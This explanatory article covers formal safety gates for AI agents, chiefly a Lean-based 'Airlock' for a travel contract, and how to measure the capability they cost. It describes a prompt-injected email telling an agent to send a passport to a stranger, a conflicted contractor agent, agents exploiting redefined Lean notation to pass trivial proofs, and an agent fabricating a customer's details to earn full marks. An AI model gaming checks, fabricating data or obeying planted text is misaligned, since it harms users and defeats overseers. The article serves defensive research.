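# The capability cost of restricting an AI agent to provably safe actions

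## What does it mean to let an AI agent take only provably safe actions?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task by taking actions, such as calling software tools, making payments, sending messages or driving motors. Developers can add a gate, a component that every action must pass before it runs. The strictest gates allow an action only if a computer has checked a mathematical proof that the action satisfies a written safety specification. Such gates stop harmful actions, but they also stop some harmless ones, delay others, and take money to build and operate. The capability cost of a gate is the useful work lost in this way, plus the extra time and money. It is one kind of alignment tax, AI safety researchers' term for the extra cost or lost performance of a safer AI system compared with a less safe alternative.

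Other safeguards have known weaknesses. Training can make an agent more likely to follow its instructions, but doesn't guarantee that it will. An agent that reads email or web pages can still treat text planted there as a command, an attack called prompt injection. A person could approve every action, but that would take up most of the time saved by delegating. The computer scientist Erik Meijer adds in *Guardians of the Agents* (2025) that people who are constantly asked for consent start to click "Allow" without reading.

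A gate needs four parts. The specification states formally what must hold for an action or its results to count as safe. The world model describes mathematically what actions can do. The verifier checks whether the agent, or whoever designed the rules, has shown that an action satisfies the specification under that model. The fallback is what the agent does when no action has passed, such as waiting, stopping or asking a person. Dalrymple and colleagues combined a specification, a world model and a verifier in their 2024 proposal for "guaranteed safe AI".

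### The travel contract

Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, explain their gate with a holiday. A family wants a three-night trip and a visa. Its agent hires another agent, which a travel agency built and runs for its own business and which the family cannot inspect. Their contract has three clauses that must hold at every instant until the job ends:

- Spending commitments, fees included, total at most 2,000 EUR.
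- The passport goes to the designated consulate and to nobody else.
- Every booked hotel has a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10.

With x standing for the records of the task, the specification reads:

B(x) ⟺ x.spent ≤ 2000 ∧ x.discl ⊆ {consulate} ∧ ∀ (h, n, m) ∈ x.booked: x.rating(h) ≥ 7

Here x.discl is the set of parties that have received the passport, and (h, n, m) is a booking of hotel h for night n at amount m. No formula can determine whether a hotel is good, so when the parties sign the contract, they agree on a fixed language model and prompt to rate hotels from photos and reviews, and they accept the recorded rating as true for the contract's purposes.

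The gate, called the Airlock, holds the passport and a 300 EUR fee that the agency receives on completion. The agent works inside it and can reach the outside world only through tools that rate a hotel, book one, download mail, send the passport, and claim the fee. Each call must come with a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of an argument. If the proof is correct, the Airlock runs the call and returns the result. Otherwise, it rejects the call and returns an error message, which the agent can respond to much as a programmer responds to a compiler error.

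Consider an illustrative session, with schematic proofs and no measured run, in which the contractor is not trying to serve the family's interests. Hotel Belvedere pays the agency a commission, so the agent tries to book it for night 1 at 260 EUR. The price is well within budget, but the records hold no rating for the Belvedere, so a successful booking would break the hotel clause. The agent would have to prove a false statement, so the Airlock rejects the call. The agent then requests a rating and gets a 5. Requesting it again returns the same recorded 5.

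Next the agent asks to book night 1 at Hotel Aurora for up to 900 EUR. Nothing has been spent yet, so the booking would bring commitments to at most 900 EUR, below the 2,000 EUR limit. The hotel's rating is 8, which is above 7, and the booking doesn't send the passport anywhere. A proof of safety therefore exists, Lean's automation can find it, and the booking goes through.

Later the agent downloads an email with instructions to send the passport to x@visa.io and tries to follow them. The Airlock rejects that call too, because the address is not the consulate's. The Airlock works without a detector for prompt injection or conflicts of interest.

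### The proof obligation

The exact statement that must be proved before a given action may run is the proof obligation. To write it down, let s be a state, meaning everything that the contract tracks at one moment. Let C(s) mean that s satisfies the contract, and let View(s) be the part of s that the agent can see. The world model supplies a relation D for each tool. D(i, s, s′) holds if a call with input i that starts in state s might pass through state s′. The relation has to cover states in the middle of a call as well as at its end, every answer that an outside service could give, and changes that the call does not cause, such as a hotel cancelling a room. For a call with input i by an agent that sees v, the obligation is:

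∀ s with View(s) = v and C(s): (∃ s′: D(i, s, s′)) ∧ (∀ s′: D(i, s, s′) ⇒ C(s′))

where s ranges over states in which the contract is active. In words: take every state that the agent cannot rule out, given what it sees and given that the contract holds so far. In each of them the call must be possible under the tool model, and every state that the model admits must satisfy the contract.

Requiring that the call be possible closes a loophole. If the model admitted no outcome for some call, the statement that all its outcomes are safe would be true simply because it had no unsafe outcomes, and the gate would allow an action about which it had no information. Ciliberto and colleagues also use the requirement to block early claims for the fee. They define the tool for claiming it so that its model has no outcomes until the trip is booked and the visa granted, which makes the obligation for an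 early claim false.

The quantifier over s accounts for information hidden from the agent. For instance, the agent never sees the passport's contents, so its proofs have to hold whatever the passport contains. Another version of the obligation accounts for changes in the world while the agent searches for a proof.

For everyday clauses, the formula simplifies to a short condition. For the budget part of a booking, the agent must prove that the amount already committed plus the new amount is at most 2,000. For a simple tool that sends documents, it must prove that the document and recipient are on the list of permitted pairs. Harder clauses give conditions that are harder to prove, but the agent still proves one call at a time and never has to justify its whole plan.

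The Airlock also has to write the obligation itself. Lean lets users redefine notation, so a requester who controlled the notation could make the obligation display correctly while actually meaning the trivial statement "true". Ciliberto and colleagues report that AI agents have already exploited redefined notation this way in a system for submitting Lean proofs.

The individual obligations guarantee by induction that the contract holds throughout the job. It holds at the start, each accepted call preserves it, and the fallback preserves it between calls. The argument works for any agent that can act on what the contract protects only through the gate.

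The fallback is therefore part of the safety argument, and it can use up resources. In the travel contract, it only waits, unless the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days run out, in which case it ends the job and returns the 300 EUR to the family. The same paper also describes an agent that rents cloud computers within a budget B. Shutting the machines down takes up to h hours, while they still cost up to r per hour, so the contract requires that the bill so far plus r × h never exceed B. At 40 EUR an hour and half an hour to shut down, the agent would have to keep 20 EUR of the budget in reserve for as long as the machines run.

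### Proof-carrying code

This division of labour, in which an untrusted party finds the proof and a trusted one checks it, comes from operating systems research in the 1990s. The kernel, the core of an operating system, sometimes has to run code from an untrusted source. *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) proposed that the supplier attach a formal proof that the code obeys the kernel's published safety policy. *Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) set out the method in detail.

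A program computes a logical formula, called the verification condition, from the code and the policy. If the formula is true, the code is safe. Whoever writes the code has to prove the formula. The kernel recomputes the formula, checks the attached proof against it, and can then run the code any number of times without further checks. Tampering with the code or the proof either makes the check fail or leaves code that is still safe. Necula tried the method on packet filters, small programs that select which network traffic an application receives. Filters hand-written in machine-level code, with proofs attached, ran ten times faster than equivalents in an interpreted language that was then a popular way to keep filters safe.

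Checking a proof is easier than finding one because the finished proof already contains the decisions that made the search hard. Finding a proof requires guessing which intermediate facts to establish, such as what stays true on every pass through a loop, and many guesses fail. The checker only tests whether each line follows from earlier ones by a permitted rule. Necula described the claim that checking is easier as a widely held intuition, not a theorem. Ciliberto and colleagues compare it to P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve.

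Recent work on Linux shows that finding a proof can take far more code than checking it. Linux accepts small user-written programs in eBPF, a descendant of that older packet-filter language, once a verifier in the kernel has found them safe. *bpf*, a proposed set of kernel patches (Sun, 2025), moves the hard reasoning out of the kernel to solvers of more than 500,000 lines of code, which the kernel does not have to trust. A checker of about 5,000 lines inside the kernel then checks the solvers' proofs, and can check an 8-megabyte proof within 3 seconds.

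### Soundness and completeness

A verifier is sound if it never accepts an action that violates the specification under the world model, and complete if it accepts every action that satisfies the specification under that model. A verifier that rejects every action is trivially sound, and one that accepts every action is trivially complete, but getting both properties is often impossible.

A gate is safe if every call it accepts meets the conditions of the proof obligation, so the most permissive safe gate accepts exactly the calls whose obligations are true. Ciliberto and colleagues prove that if a contract is rich enough for its obligations to be undecidable, any safe gate that always reaches its own verdict must reject some call it could safely have accepted. Undecidable means that no program can answer yes or no correctly for every obligation, and a safe gate that always reached its own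 verdict and accepted every call with a true obligation would be such a program. A gate that checks proofs avoids this limit because it can accept any call for which somebody finds a proof. But the agent has to find the proof, and Ciliberto and colleagues say that no general procedure can do that for every obligation.

Simple rules can forbid safe actions even when safety is decidable. For example, a cap of 600 EUR on each of the three nights is easy to check and keeps the total within the 2,000 EUR budget. But it also forbids paying 900 EUR for the first night and 500 EUR for each of the other two, which would total 1,900 EUR.

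When a safety gate cannot be both sound and complete, designers give up completeness, because wrongly accepting an action can do much more harm than wrongly rejecting one. A wrong rejection loses a booking or makes the agent try again, but a wrong acceptance may put the passport in a stranger's mailbox, which cannot be undone. A wrong acceptance also breaks the induction on which the guarantee for the whole job rests. An agent under an attacker's influence will search for unsafe calls that the gate accepts, so designers cannot assume that a rare gap will rarely be used.

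The Linux verifier shows how requiring proof of safety can block harmless behavior, though it checks programs and not the actions of an AI agent. Fink (2026) explains in *Proof-Carrying Verification for eBPF* that the verifier has to reconstruct from low-level code facts that the compiler may already have had available, and must reject the program when it cannot. Sun gives an example in which a value can only be 0 or −134, and a forbidden instruction runs only if the value is −136. The verifier tracks a range of possible values that includes −136, so it rejects the harmless program. A 715-step proof establishes that the instruction can never run. Of 512 programs that the verifier had rejected, 403 passed once the kernel could accept proofs from outside. Because the sample contains only known rejections, this figure measures how many of them proofs can reverse, not how often the verifier is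 wrong in ordinary use.

Completeness is relative to the specification and the model, so even a complete verifier can reject harmless actions. Rejecting harmless actions for any reason is called conservatism, a wider category than incompleteness. Suppose the travel agent has already committed 1,150 EUR and wants to book a room with a cap of 900 EUR. The contract counts commitments, so the total would be 2,050 EUR, and the Airlock correctly rejects the call. If the hotel would have charged only 800 EUR, the family has lost a trip that would have cost 1,950 EUR.

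### The range of gates

A machine-checked proof for every action is the most demanding design. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, built a gate called FORGE that asks the agent for no proof at all. It decides each call by fixed rules in Datalog, a language that computer scientists first developed for querying databases. One rule reads:

Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a)

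FORGE blocks an action if it sends something to an outsider, depends on untrusted input and carries sensitive data. Further rules trace these dependencies back through earlier messages and tool results, so an email counts as tainted even if the untrusted web page it depends on came several steps earlier. Evaluation always ends with a definite verdict. FORGE is guaranteed to enforce the policy, provided that every action goes through it and the facts it receives are true. Whoever writes the rules has to show separately that obeying the policy keeps the budget or the passport safe.

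Meijer proposes verifying the whole plan before any of it runs. The model writes out all its tool calls as a structured program, and analysis tools or theorem provers check that program against the security policy. A malicious email that the plan fetches later cannot add a step to it. Meijer reported that nobody had formally measured how this affects an agent's usefulness, but expects planning in code to improve the agent's reasoning.

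With a shield, the analysis happens even earlier. Engineers use a model of the system to work out which actions could lead to an unsafe state, then build a component that blocks or replaces those actions while the system runs. Ciliberto and colleagues cite shield synthesis by Bloem and colleagues (2015) and its use by Alshiekh and colleagues (2018) in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and reward. Safety holds within the analysed model whatever controller is behind the shield, even a learned policy that nobody understands.

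The remaining option is a second language model that judges each call, often against a policy in ordinary language. This is the only one of these designs that gives no formal guarantee. Its resistance to attack can only be measured by testing, and a test covers only the attacks that somebody thought to try. A judge can still be useful inside a stricter gate. The travel contract, for example, uses one to rate hotels. The proof shows that the Aurora's recorded rating is 8, but not that the Aurora is a nice hotel. A hotel could get booked by writing its description to manipulate the rating, but it could not break the budget or obtain the passport.

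A system's name doesn't reliably indicate which kind of gate it has. Tagliabue and Greco (2025), in *Safe, Untrusted, "Proof-Carrying" AI Agents*, put "proof-carrying" in quotation marks when they applied it to agents that work on a company's data stores. Ciliberto and colleagues point out that Wang's *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (2026) uses "proof" for structured evidence such as approval receipts, which is helpful for audits but isn't a derivation that a checker could verify.

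### What the guarantee is relative to

Every formal guarantee here is relative to the specification and the world model. Meijer gives an example of a specification that falls short. A user asks an agent to delete foo.txt and bar.txt, and the formal condition is that neither file exists afterwards. The agent proposes to delete every text file in the folder, and the plan passes because it meets the condition. It fails only after somebody adds that all other files must stay as they were. The travel contract could have the same kind of flaw. If it required a flight and a hotel but not matching dates, every call could carry a valid proof and the trip would still be useless.

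The world model can be wrong even when the specification is right. Ciliberto and colleagues assume that the payment provider never charges more than the limit on each payment instruction. If the provider in fact tolerates charges 5 per cent over the limit, an agent with 2,000 EUR of proved commitments could cost the family 2,100 EUR, even though every proof is valid. Ciliberto and colleagues propose recording each limit plus its tolerance. The budget clause then protects the family again, but the agent can issue payment limits of only about 1,905 EUR in total.

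## Where does the loss come from, and how should it be measured?

A gate can lose useful work at several points between an agent's request and a finished task, and each point needs a different remedy. To tell them apart, take one moment in a task and sort the actions open to the agent into five sets:

- A: every action that the agent could request.
- R: the actions that would do no harm in reality.
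- M: the actions that satisfy the specification under the world model, so that their proof obligations are true.
- P: the actions whose obligations have a proof that the verifier would accept.
- F: the actions for which the agent finds such a proof in time.

When the specification and the model are right, each set contains the next:

A ⊇ R ⊇ M ⊇ P ⊇ F

The gate lets only actions in F run. It is meant to stop actions in A but not in R, which are harmful, but it also stops actions in R but not in F, which are harmless.

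### The gaps between the sets

An action in R but not in M is a loss to conservatism. One example was the booking with a 900 EUR cap for which the hotel would have charged only 800 EUR. As Ciliberto and colleagues note, a false obligation doesn't imply that the call would break the contract, because the model may admit outcomes that never occur. Some of this loss is unavoidable, since the family could not have known the final bill either. (From here on, conservatism means only this gap, so as not to count a loss twice.)

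Other losses to conservatism come from mistakes in the specification. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) used a language model to turn customer-service policies into rules for a rule-check gate. A clause about authenticating the user before any action became a rule that blocked every tool until the user had authenticated, including the two lookup tools that do the authenticating, so no conversation could get past it. The compiler now checks for such defects before the rules go live.

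An action in M but not in P is a loss to missing proofs, because it is safe under the model but no proof of that exists in the verifier's logic. Rule-check gates have a similar gap. For example, the nightly cap of 600 EUR forbids some trips that the total budget allows.

An action in P but not in F is lost to a timeout. Gates that only check rules lose few actions this way, because evaluating the rules takes little time. For gates that depend on a prover, how much capability a timeout removes depends on the fallback. In *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026), a language model drafts a whole plan, and the automated program verifier Dafny checks it against the specification before any tool runs. If the plan still fails after a fixed number of repairs, the agent proceeds with the best partly verified plan, and a simpler monitor checks each call. The agent can therefore still complete a task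 after a proof search fails, whereas the Airlock never runs a call without a proof.

Allowing more time for proofs can increase conservatism. The world changes while the agent searches for a proof, so the Airlock requires a proof that the call would still be safe after any change the model allows during that time. The agent in the earlier example rents cloud computers at up to 40 EUR an hour. If it allows 15 minutes to find a proof, it must show that its next purchase would be safe even if the bill had grown by 10 EUR. Near the budget limit, it therefore cannot make some purchases that a faster prover could have justified.

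A wrong model or specification breaks the nesting, because M then no longer lies inside R. Soundness only keeps P inside M. To get from M to R, Ciliberto and colleagues need three conditions on the match between the model and the world:

- The model must include everything that a call can actually do.
- The records must go on describing the world truthfully. A record that the hotel confirmed the room on Monday stays true after a cancellation, but a record that the room is confirmed does not.
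- Any situation that fits compliant records must be one that the parties would call safe.

If one of these fails, the gate can accept a harmful action that has a valid proof. That is a safety failure, not a capability loss, but one error can cause both. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, points out that a flawed specification can both block legitimate routes and let unsafe plans through.

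### Recovery and overhead

When the gate rejects an action, the agent fails the task only if it can't find another way to finish it. Suppose the gate lets an agent cancel a customer's flight but then rejects the replacement booking. Both decisions may be correct, but the customer is left without a flight. He et al. check whole plans in advance partly to avoid such dead ends.

*SecureClaw* (2026), which describes a gate based on policy checks, isolates this loss by comparing runs with and without a recovery step. Recovery raised task completion by 16.0 percentage points on one set of tests and 26.7 on another, without letting more attacks succeed. The possible gain depends on the model behind the agent. In *The Detour Is the Danger* (2026), DeepSeek V4 Pro completed nearly every task with blocking alone, so guidance after a rejection could add little.

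Overhead is the extra time and money that checking takes, even when it causes no task to fail. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) counts calls to language models and tokens, the units of text by which providers usually bill. It also reports the most expensive runs, because an average can hide a few very long loops of rejection and revision. Its verifier is a language model, and its gated agents used two to nearly three times as many tokens as the ungated one, partly because of an added planning step. Yu and colleagues' rules, by contrast, take microseconds. Few researchers measure overhead. Five of the six enforcement systems that Dantas and colleagues compared had no usable figure for it, and none of the 38 studies reported how much longer a whole task took.

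### Success rates

To measure the capability cost, evaluators can run the same agent on the same tasks with and without the gate. Let cᵢ be 1 if run i completes its task correctly and 0 otherwise, and let vᵢ be 1 if the run contains at least one violation of the specification and 0 otherwise. Over n runs, Sah and colleagues define:

Success rate: SR = (1/n) Σ cᵢ

Safe success rate: SSR = (1/n) Σ cᵢ(1 − vᵢ)

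Unsafe success rate: USR = SR − SSR = (1/n) Σ cᵢvᵢ

An agent can act unsafely and still get full marks if the scorer checks only the end result. Sah and colleagues used τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service for an airline and an online shop. In one run, a customer wanted to change a delivery address but hesitated to share identifying details. The agent made up a name and postcode, the lookup tool accepted them, and the run got full marks. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) calls such cases corrupt successes. It examines 32 airline runs in which GPT-5 got full marks but a language-model judge reported violations, and confirms violations in 30.

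Sah and colleagues also report a recovery rate, which is the share of runs with at least one intervention, such as a rejection, that still end in success. This rate can mislead because it includes unsafe successes. For one combination of model and gate on the shop tasks, it was 16.6 per cent even though no run succeeded safely.

### An invented example

In an invented example, an agent without a gate completes 70 of 100 tasks, 15 of them unsafely. Its success rate is 70 per cent, its unsafe success rate is 15 per cent and its safe success rate is 55 per cent. Its developer then adds a gate that blocks every violation.

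| | Safe completions |
|---|---|
| Without the gate | 55 |
| Lost to conservatism | −8 |
| Lost to missing proofs | −4 |
| Lost to timeouts | −5 |
| Lost to failed recovery | −3 |
| Unsafe attempts that become safe completions | +9 |
| With the gate | 44 |

The gate also blocks the other 6 unsafe completions, and for those the agent finds no safe route. Safe completions fall by 11, from 55 to 44, while the raw count falls by 26, from 70 to 44. Which figure is the capability cost depends on what an unsafe completion is worth. Let w be its value relative to a safe one. The loss, in units of safe completions, is then:

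L(w) = (55 − 44) + w(15 − 0) = 11 + 15w

The loss is 26 for someone who values unsafe completions as highly as safe ones (w = 1) and 11 for someone who considers them worthless (w = 0). If unsafe completions do harm, w is negative, and the loss is zero at w = −11/15, or about −0.73. At w = −1, where each unsafe completion cancels the benefit of a safe one, the gate produces a net gain of 4.

A single w is a simplification, since the violations in *Beyond Task Completion* include both unauthorised compensation, which costs the airline money, and needless transfers to human staff, which mostly waste time. The formula also omits overhead and violations in runs that fail anyway. Those violations can do just as much harm, and a gate prevents them too, so evaluators should count violations across all runs.

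The gate prevented 20 safe completions, although the net loss was only 11, and the 20 is the number to look at when deciding what to improve. Attributing those 20 to causes is harder in practice than in the table, because several causes can affect one task. In Sah and colleagues' gated runs, the success rate was 21.3 per cent without rejections or tool errors, 18.7 with rejections only, 13.1 with tool errors only and 7.7 with both. The combined drop is larger than the sum of the separate drops, though hard tasks probably produce more of both problems. Switching one component on and off, as in *SecureClaw*, gives clearer evidence of its effect.

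Something similar to the 9 conversions happens in real systems. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports that simple rule checks can raise task success by stopping the agent from silently corrupting a database in ways it could not repair later. This benefit appears in the raw success rate if the scorer already counts such corruption as failure, and otherwise only in the safe success rate. On the shop tasks of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, Yu and colleagues found that with the checks, raw success fell from 52.4 to 50.2 per cent, a change within statistical noise, while safe success rose from 41.0 to 47.8 per cent. The gain nearly disappears if the shop's policy is read as letting a customer's single "yes" cover several announced changes, because the agent's safe success rate without the checks is then already 47.1 per cent.

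### Why violation counts are not enough

A gate that rejects every action has a perfect violation score but is useless, so the violation rate alone doesn't show whether an agent has become more careful or has mostly stopped working. On the airline tasks, Yu and colleagues' gate cut the share of database changes that broke the policy from 66.3 to 2.6 per cent, but the agent also made only a third as many changes. Yu and colleagues therefore also report the number of changes per run and safe completions, which rose. In He and colleagues' shop tests with Gemini 3 Flash, every method they compared with their own kept more than 90 per cent of runs free of violations, yet fewer than 40 per cent of tasks ended in a safe success.

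A violation rate of zero can also result from how evaluators count violations. If they use the same rules that the gate enforces, a working gate will always score perfectly. Yu and colleagues wrote a separate set of reference rules for this reason. When an audit showed that the shop version of these rules lacked two clauses, they added the clauses, and the gated agent's violation rate rose from 3.3 to 6.9 per cent because the gate had no rule for either.

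Completion scores can also mislead, because on some tasks the correct outcome is an unchanged database. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that does nothing passes 38 per cent of τ-bench's airline tasks and 6 per cent of its shop tasks. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) likewise found that an empty run passes 5 of 115 shop tasks. A gate that blocked everything could therefore achieve a safe success rate of 38 per cent on the airline tasks. Sah and colleagues' agents had raw success rates of only 23 to 29 per cent on those tasks, with or without a gate. Evaluations should report the score of an agent that does nothing alongside any safe success rate.

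A better test penalises needless refusal. *EpiSEM-Bench* (2026) consists of 300 matched pairs of tasks, where acting is safe in one task and unsafe in the other. If an agent stops or hands over to a person without completing the safe task, the benchmark records a false abstention, so an agent that refuses everything cannot score well. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) reports a benign-block rate, which is how often a gate stops harmless actions. It also cites earlier monitors that caught most attacks but raised an alarm on 29.3 per cent of harmless runs. The benign-block rate measures conservatism directly, but it doesn't give the number of lost tasks, because an agent may recover from a block and still finish its task.

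### The alignment tax

Wiktionary's entry for *alignment tax* traces the term to an August 2019 talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, who attributed the idea to the AI researcher and writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Christiano meant the competence that somebody gives up by insisting on an AI that robustly tries to do what they want. Yudkowsky had argued earlier, in *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time* (2017), that an aligned AI takes longer to build because alignment requires extra code and testing and rules out some shortcuts. On a version of the page on the Alignment Forum, readers can vote on whether a careful project would need at least two more years or 50 per cent more time than a reckless one, whichever is less.

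LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* includes developers' time, computing power and lost performance in the tax, as well as money. markovial and Dakara write that with no tax, there is no reason to use the unaligned system, while with the maximum tax, alignment destroys all performance. A gate that rejects everything imposes the maximum tax.

Jan Leike, an alignment researcher, describes three kinds of alignment tax in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. A performance tax is a drop in what the system can do, such as the 11 lost safe completions. A development tax is the effort of making the system safe. For a gate, that includes writing the specification, which took He and colleagues a few hours for each benchmark. A time-to-deployment tax is the delay before a sufficiently safe system is ready. A one-off development cost can be spread over many users, but Leike thinks even a 10 per cent performance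 tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market.

Leike also proposes expressing lost performance in money, as the cost of the extra computing power needed to restore it. If a system must always produce two answers and keep the better one to match its rival, the tax is 100 per cent. For a gate, this conversion works only for part of the loss. In the invented example, more computing power might restore the 5 completions lost to timeouts and some of the 3 lost to failed recoveries. It would not restore the 8 lost to conservatism or the 4 lost to missing proofs while the specification, the model and the verifier's logic stay the same.

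The size of the loss also depends on what the gated agent is compared with. In the example, it makes 11 fewer safe completions than the ungated agent. But for an organisation that would never let an ungated agent handle its payments, the gate makes 44 automated completions possible, which should be weighed against the cost of building and running the gate.

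## How much can a specification say and still be checked?

A gate can enforce only what its specification language can express, but more expressive languages are usually harder to check automatically. The choice of language therefore partly determines which harmless actions the gate rejects. If the language is too weak to describe safety precisely, designers have to forbid more than they mean to. A more expressive language can avoid this, but the gate may then reject a safe action because nobody finds a proof in time.

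### From allowlists to Lean

The simplest specification is an allowlist, a finite list of permitted actions such as "send the passport to the consulate". Checking a call takes a single lookup, but the lookup ignores how the agent arrived at the call. In an example from Palumbo and colleagues, sending an email is harmless if its text depends only on a public document, but dangerous if it depends on both an untrusted document and a sensitive file. An allowlist permits both emails or neither, depending on whether it includes the email tool.

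Datalog can tell the two emails apart, because a Datalog rule can refer to itself:

Tainted(e) :- UntrustedInput(e)

Tainted(e) :- DependsOn(e, e′), Tainted(e′)

The second rule passes the taint along a chain of messages of any length. Datalog has polynomial data complexity, which means that for a fixed set of rules, the time to reach a verdict grows at most polynomially with the number of recorded facts. The reason is simple. With n recorded items, there are at most nᵏ ways to fill in a rule with k variables, and evaluation never creates new items. The second rule has two variables, so 1,000 events give at most a million combinations. (The bound doesn't cover outside functions that a rule may call, such as a classifier.)

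Datalog has no built-in support for time or uncertainty. To limit an agent to five payments an hour, whoever writes the rules has to handle the timestamps by hand. Plain Datalog also works only on recorded facts, so it cannot check whether a budget would hold for every price a hotel might charge.

SMT solvers can answer that question. SMT stands for satisfiability modulo theories, and these programs search for values that make a formula true, where the formula can mix logic with arithmetic. To check a booking, the gate asks the solver for a counterexample. Take the earlier booking, with 1,150 EUR already committed and a cap of 900 EUR:

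∃ c: 0 ≤ c ≤ 900 ∧ 1150 + c > 2000

The solver finds a solution, such as c = 900, so the gate rejects the booking. If the agent had committed only 1,000 EUR, the solver would prove that no such c exists, and the booking would be safe.

A solver can always decide a formula in linear arithmetic, which allows sums, comparisons and multiplication by fixed numbers. The problem is NP-complete, so every known method takes exponential time on some formulas, but everyday clauses produce short formulas. Linear arithmetic cannot express a bill calculated by multiplying an unknown number of machines by an unknown number of hours. If a language allows unrestricted multiplication of unknown whole numbers, no program can decide every formula in it.

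Dantas and colleagues describe a gate of this type, Agent-C, which runs an SMT solver while the language model is writing its next tool call. With Agent-C, GPT-5's compliance with rules about the order of actions rose from 83.7 to 100 per cent. Its task success also rose, from 66.1 to 70.6 per cent, because Agent-C steers the model to a permitted call, whereas other gates would only block the forbidden one.

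Rules about order are the speciality of temporal logic. Linear temporal logic (LTL) adds operators such as G p ("p holds at every step from now on") and F p ("p holds now or at some later step"). With p W q meaning that p holds until q does, or forever if q never does, "no access to customer data before authentication" becomes:

¬access W authenticated

LTL cannot express a running total of arbitrary amounts or a comparison between two runs. A rule like "nobody can learn the passport number from the agent's emails" needs such a comparison, because it requires runs with different passport numbers to look the same from outside.

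The amount of computation LTL requires depends on how it is used. To watch a run, engineers translate the formula once into a finite state machine, after which each step takes a table lookup, although the machine can be very large. To build a shield, they have to solve a harder problem called synthesis, which is finding a strategy that satisfies the formula whatever the environment does. Amir Pnueli and Roni Rosner proved in 1989 that synthesis from LTL takes doubly exponential time in the worst case, roughly 2 to the power 2ⁿ for a formula of length n. That is about 4 billion at n = 5 and about 18 billion billion at n = 6.

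Engineers can avoid most of this cost by restricting themselves to a fragment called GR(1), short for generalised reactivity of rank 1. Apart from starting conditions and step-by-step rules, a GR(1) specification has the form:

(GF a₁ ∧ … ∧ GF aₘ) → (GF g₁ ∧ … ∧ GF gₖ)

GF a means that a happens again and again without end. A specification might require that if the airline's server keeps coming back online, the agent keeps clearing its queue of refunds. Nir Piterman, Pnueli and Yaniv Sa'ar showed in 2006 that synthesis for this form takes time at most proportional to N³, where N is the number of states in the model. N can still be large because each yes-or-no variable doubles it, so twenty variables give about a million states.

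Lean's logic is at least as expressive as higher-order logic, which covers statements about all functions, all sets or all programs. It can express the rule that a tax program must give the correct amount for every possible household. Somebody must first define the correct amount, because Lean cannot express an undefined concept. Ciliberto and colleagues also use Lean for the general theorems about their design, so a computer has checked those too, and each theorem lists its assumptions. Because Lean is so expressive, no procedure can find a proof of every true obligation.

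### What a run-time monitor can enforce

Some rules are easy to write but impossible for a gate to enforce. Fred Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) studied this problem for monitors that watch a program step by step and can stop it before its next action.

Such a monitor knows the past and the action in front of it, but not the future. If it stops a run, the reason must lie in what it has seen. So it can enforce a rule only if every run that breaks the rule reaches a point at which the violation is final, whatever happens later. Let P be the set of runs that a rule permits. The condition is:

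if σ ∉ P, then σ has a finite beginning τ such that no continuation of τ is in P

Computer scientists call rules of this kind safety properties. "The agent must never send the passport to a stranger" is one, because once the passport has been sent, nothing later can undo the violation. The monitor refuses the step that would complete the violation.

By contrast, a monitor never has grounds to step in under the rule "The agent must eventually tell the customer about the cancellation." Even after a year of silence, the agent has not broken the rule, because it could still send the message. Stopping the agent would only ensure that the customer never hears. Rules like this, which every finite history could still go on to satisfy, are called liveness properties.

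Adding a deadline such as "within 24 hours" turns the rule into a safety property, because a violation is final once the 24 hours are over, and the monitor can then detect it. But the monitor cannot enforce the deadline by blocking actions, because it cannot stop time from passing. Schneider's condition is therefore necessary but not sufficient, because the monitor must also be able to prevent the step that causes the violation. To meet a deadline, the gate needs a fallback action, like the travel contract's refund after 30 days. Jay Ligatti, Lujo Bauer and David Walker later showed that monitors that can insert and suppress actions can enforce some rules outside Schneider's class.

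The distinction between safety and liveness matters for capability because an agent's usefulness depends mostly on liveness properties, such as "the agent must eventually book the trip." An agent that does nothing satisfies every rule that only forbids actions, so a gate that only blocks actions can guarantee that nothing forbidden happens, but not that the agent gets anything done.

Schneider's argument also excludes rules that compare runs, such as the one about the passport number, because a monitor observes only the current run. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) settle for a weaker guarantee, explicit secrecy. Their gate stops an agent from copying secret data into a public message, but an observer might still infer something about that data from which tools the agent calls. Preventing this too would essentially require banning every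 publicly visible action after the agent has read anything secret, which they consider too restrictive.

### The price of coarse rules

The most direct measurement of what a coarse specification costs comes from Palumbo and colleagues, who put different rule checks around the same agent. They used AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, travel and Slack tasks in which attackers plant instructions in the data that the agent reads. Each set-up ran five times through 97 tasks without attacks and 949 with them. The agent was GPT-4o, and AgentDojo's built-in defence, which repeats the user's request after each batch of tool results, was on throughout. The results, in per cent, were:

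| Gate | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7 | 72.5 | 14.1 |
| Allowlist of tools | 73.4 | 69.5 | 3.1 |
| Provenance rules | 62.5 | 63.8 | 0.9 |
| Information-flow rules | 33.2 | 34.4 | 0.6 |

Another language model chose the allowlist from the user's request, so that gate doesn't guarantee that the list is right. The other two gates are sets of Datalog rules in FORGE and differ only in how finely they check an action.

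The information-flow rules apply to the agent's whole context. They forbid every consequential call once the agent has read anything untrusted, and they forbid sending confidential data to anyone not cleared for it. The provenance rules instead check where each argument of a call came from. They allow a payment even after the agent has read an untrusted web page, if the user asked for a payment and the recipient's account came from the user's request or another trusted source.

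The task completion rate was 29.3 percentage points higher under the finer rules, with almost no loss of security. The benchmark counts some attacks as successful even when the gate blocks every harmful call. When Palumbo and colleagues excluded those attacks, 0.2 per cent of attacks succeeded under the provenance rules and 0.3 per cent under the information-flow rules.

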